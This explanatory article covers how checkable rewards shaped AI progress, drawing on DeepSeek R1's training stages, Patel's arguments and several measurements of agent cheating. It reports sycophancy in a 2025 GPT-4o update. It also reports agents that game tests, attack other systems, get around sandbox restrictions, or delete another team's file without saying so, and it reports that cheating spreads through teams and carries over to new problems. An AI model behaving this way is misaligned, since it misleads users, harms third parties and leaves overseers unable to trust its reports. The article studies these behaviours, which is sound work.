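| Users like the answer | thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI, for a GPT-4o update in April 2025 |

### Progress by type of task

OpenAI reported in September 2024 that raters strongly preferred its new reasoning model, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The two models differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused this pattern.

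DeepSeek's results for successive versions of R1 are more informative. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and a judge scores Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Version | Training it had just received | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement with rules only | 77.9% | 1444 | 53.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 77.0 | 50.1 |
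| Dev2 | reinforcement on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 1687 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | imitation of reasoning and general examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | reinforcement with rules, then also reward models | 79.8% | 2029 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement on reasoning tasks added 15 points on AIME but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 4. The final stage added less than 2 points on AIME and about 17 on Arena-Hard. The table has no row for the model just before the preference rewards were introduced, so some of the final gain may have come from the earlier 1,300 steps rather than from those rewards. DeepSeek-V3 had also compared the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The benchmark therefore measures something close to what the reward model learned and isn't an independent test here.

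Scores in mathematics have since risen faster than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed forecasts in October 2026, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of that year. They reached 94% by September. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. In code, no model reached 50% on FrontierCode 2.0 when it was released in October, but that benchmark also covers qualities that ordinary tests miss.

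Progress in writing is harder to measure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical writing in Chinese. DeepSeek's model won 66% of 527 comparisons of reports and lost 31%. For news articles, it won 27 comparisons and lost 22, a gap that two equally good models would match or exceed more than half the time. Even the clearer result, for reports, shows only which model did better, not how good either model's reports are or how much they have improved since 2024.

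The measures for humour and advice have other limits. The votes that Spangher and colleagues collected show how people received existing jokes, not whether models have become funnier. A high HealthBench score doesn't show that anyone who followed the advice was better off. Models may therefore have improved more in these areas than the available numbers show.

Researchers have also begun to build scorers for writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimised without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text, known as "AI slop". The paper describes a model trained with a reward meant to recognise expert writing. On its rubric, human text scored 10.0, the base model 2.8 and the trained model 8.2. Because the same rubric supplied the reward, human readers would have to confirm the improvement.

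### Cheap repetition and other explanations

The record in mathematics fits verifier's law, but Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that ease of checking is only part of the explanation. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he asks why models have improved so slowly at using computers through the screen, even though the results are easy to check. It is easy to tell, for example, whether the right item was ordered from a website.

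Patel answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. For a coding task, the developer can give each of a thousand agents an identical copy of the project. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this currently takes a lot of labour.

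Reinforcement learning can require millions of attempts. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If each attempt occupied a live website for an hour, and only one could run at a time, that many attempts would take about 600 years.

Wei's conditions for verifier's law cover some of this, because they require a check that is fast and can handle many solutions at once. They don't require that the task can start again from the same state. For example, anyone can check who won an election, but the count comes after months of campaigning, and no candidate can rerun the campaign with one speech changed.

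A program can score software engineering work, but DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on it because the tests took too long to run. As a result, R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks.

Patel also accepts that data matters. Pretraining data contains far less good material combining images and text than good text alone, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of a model's context. Both could have slowed progress on computer use even if practice took few resources.

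Effort and demand are harder to separate from checkability. Developers may have worked more on mathematics because it was easy to score, in which case checkability produced progress partly by attracting effort. Demand could explain some of the attention to code, which companies buy, but probably not the attention to competition mathematics. In OpenAI's 2022 data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up most customer requests, so demand alone would have favoured those tasks.

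### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Scores for general requests can go wrong even when they come directly from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

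An invented example shows how a fairly small change in weight can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank answer = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.5 + 0.3w

The frank answer has the higher combined score as long as w, the weight of the ratings, is below one third. Raising w from 30% to 35% therefore reverses which answer training makes more likely, even though the individual scores for each answer stay the same.

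OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to share the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide whether to release a model measured it.

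OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later committed to blocking releases over such problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.

The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also included newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

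### Agents that cheat on checkable work

With checkable tasks, the corresponding problem is an agent that passes the stated test but ignores its purpose. The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

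The figures for the Claude models and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
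| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the bottom of the table are large, but those at the top may not mean much. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than tampering with a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A program can easily measure the freed space, but a test that measures only that doesn't check whether another team still needs the deleted file.

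The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested models for cheating and found it in every one. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. Chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. The tasks were cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits, so these figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

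The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's conclusion that training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect cheating, and that capability alone doesn't explain it. To cheat, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. Gray Swan's results fit the institute's conclusion, since capable models from different companies had very different rates.

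How often agents cheat also depends on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When researchers told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An agent's low cheating rate when working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in a team.

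Detecting cheating is partly a matter of judgement, because people and language models can both miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect cheating, at least when an agent uses one of those shortcuts.

Evidence from ordinary use is much less systematic. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them, labeling 9.1% as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. The complaints come from sites such as GitHub, where programmers gather, and nobody has verified the incidents. These percentages are shares of complaints, so we can't tell how often agents behave this way without knowing how many tasks they performed.

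### Whether skills carry over from checkable tasks

Developers could manage without good scorers for writing or business if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over. Patel describes this as the leading companies' main research bet. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments to learn general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. Supporters point out that models already solve longer and more ambitious problems. A model that can learn a job from the material it is given may not need a scorer for that job during training.

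R1's training stages provide some evidence that gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks transfer to other questions with definite answers, but not to all checkable tasks. The training raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, from 74.1% to 83.8%. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, rose only from 71.7% to 72.0%.

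In a controlled experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a model trained only on mathematics did clearly worse on open-ended benchmarks than one that spent half its training on open-ended prompts. This result also weakens the case for the strongest version of the bet. Both experiments involved far less training than the companies now plan, so broader training could still transfer better.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats AI companies' purchases as evidence against transfer. The companies pay suppliers to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need this separate practice. But the purchases are also consistent with a belief in transfer, since a company might buy many environments because it expected variety to produce general skill.

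In the 2026 essay, Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones. Patel reasons that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office tasks to building a company. Patel admits this may read too much into the remark, which was about the length of text a model handles.

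Cheating can carry over to new problems too. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved to a new problem without further training and with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. InternetUA also reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A flawed checker in one field could therefore affect how a model behaves in others.

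Patel's preferred solution is for models to learn from the work they do after release. A user might work with a model for a week and then give it a thumbs-up, and the developer would train what the model learned that week into its parameters. This method doesn't need a program to check the work, but the developer still relies on the user's approval to choose which weeks to train on. The GPT-4o update shows one way this could fail, since users may approve of a model that agrees with them too readily.

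### Many changes at once

These explanations are difficult to test by comparing successive models, because developers change the data, the amount of training and the rewards together. The *RLHF Book* reports that reinforcement learning for R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, around 5% of the pretraining total, and that developers have since greatly increased the computation they use for post-training. A newer model may be better at mathematics because its checker improved or because it was trained far more with the same one.

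Verma notes that the published record also consists of only the small fraction of training runs that worked. If several companies tried to train models on humour with a rubric and failed, outsiders would probably never hear of it, and the lack of published results would look like a lack of interest.

A developer could test Patel's argument with a coding task that is easy to check and easy to repeat. One model would practise with as many attempts as it needed, and another would have the same checker but only a few attempts at each problem. If the second model learned almost as much, easy repetition would matter less than Patel thinks.
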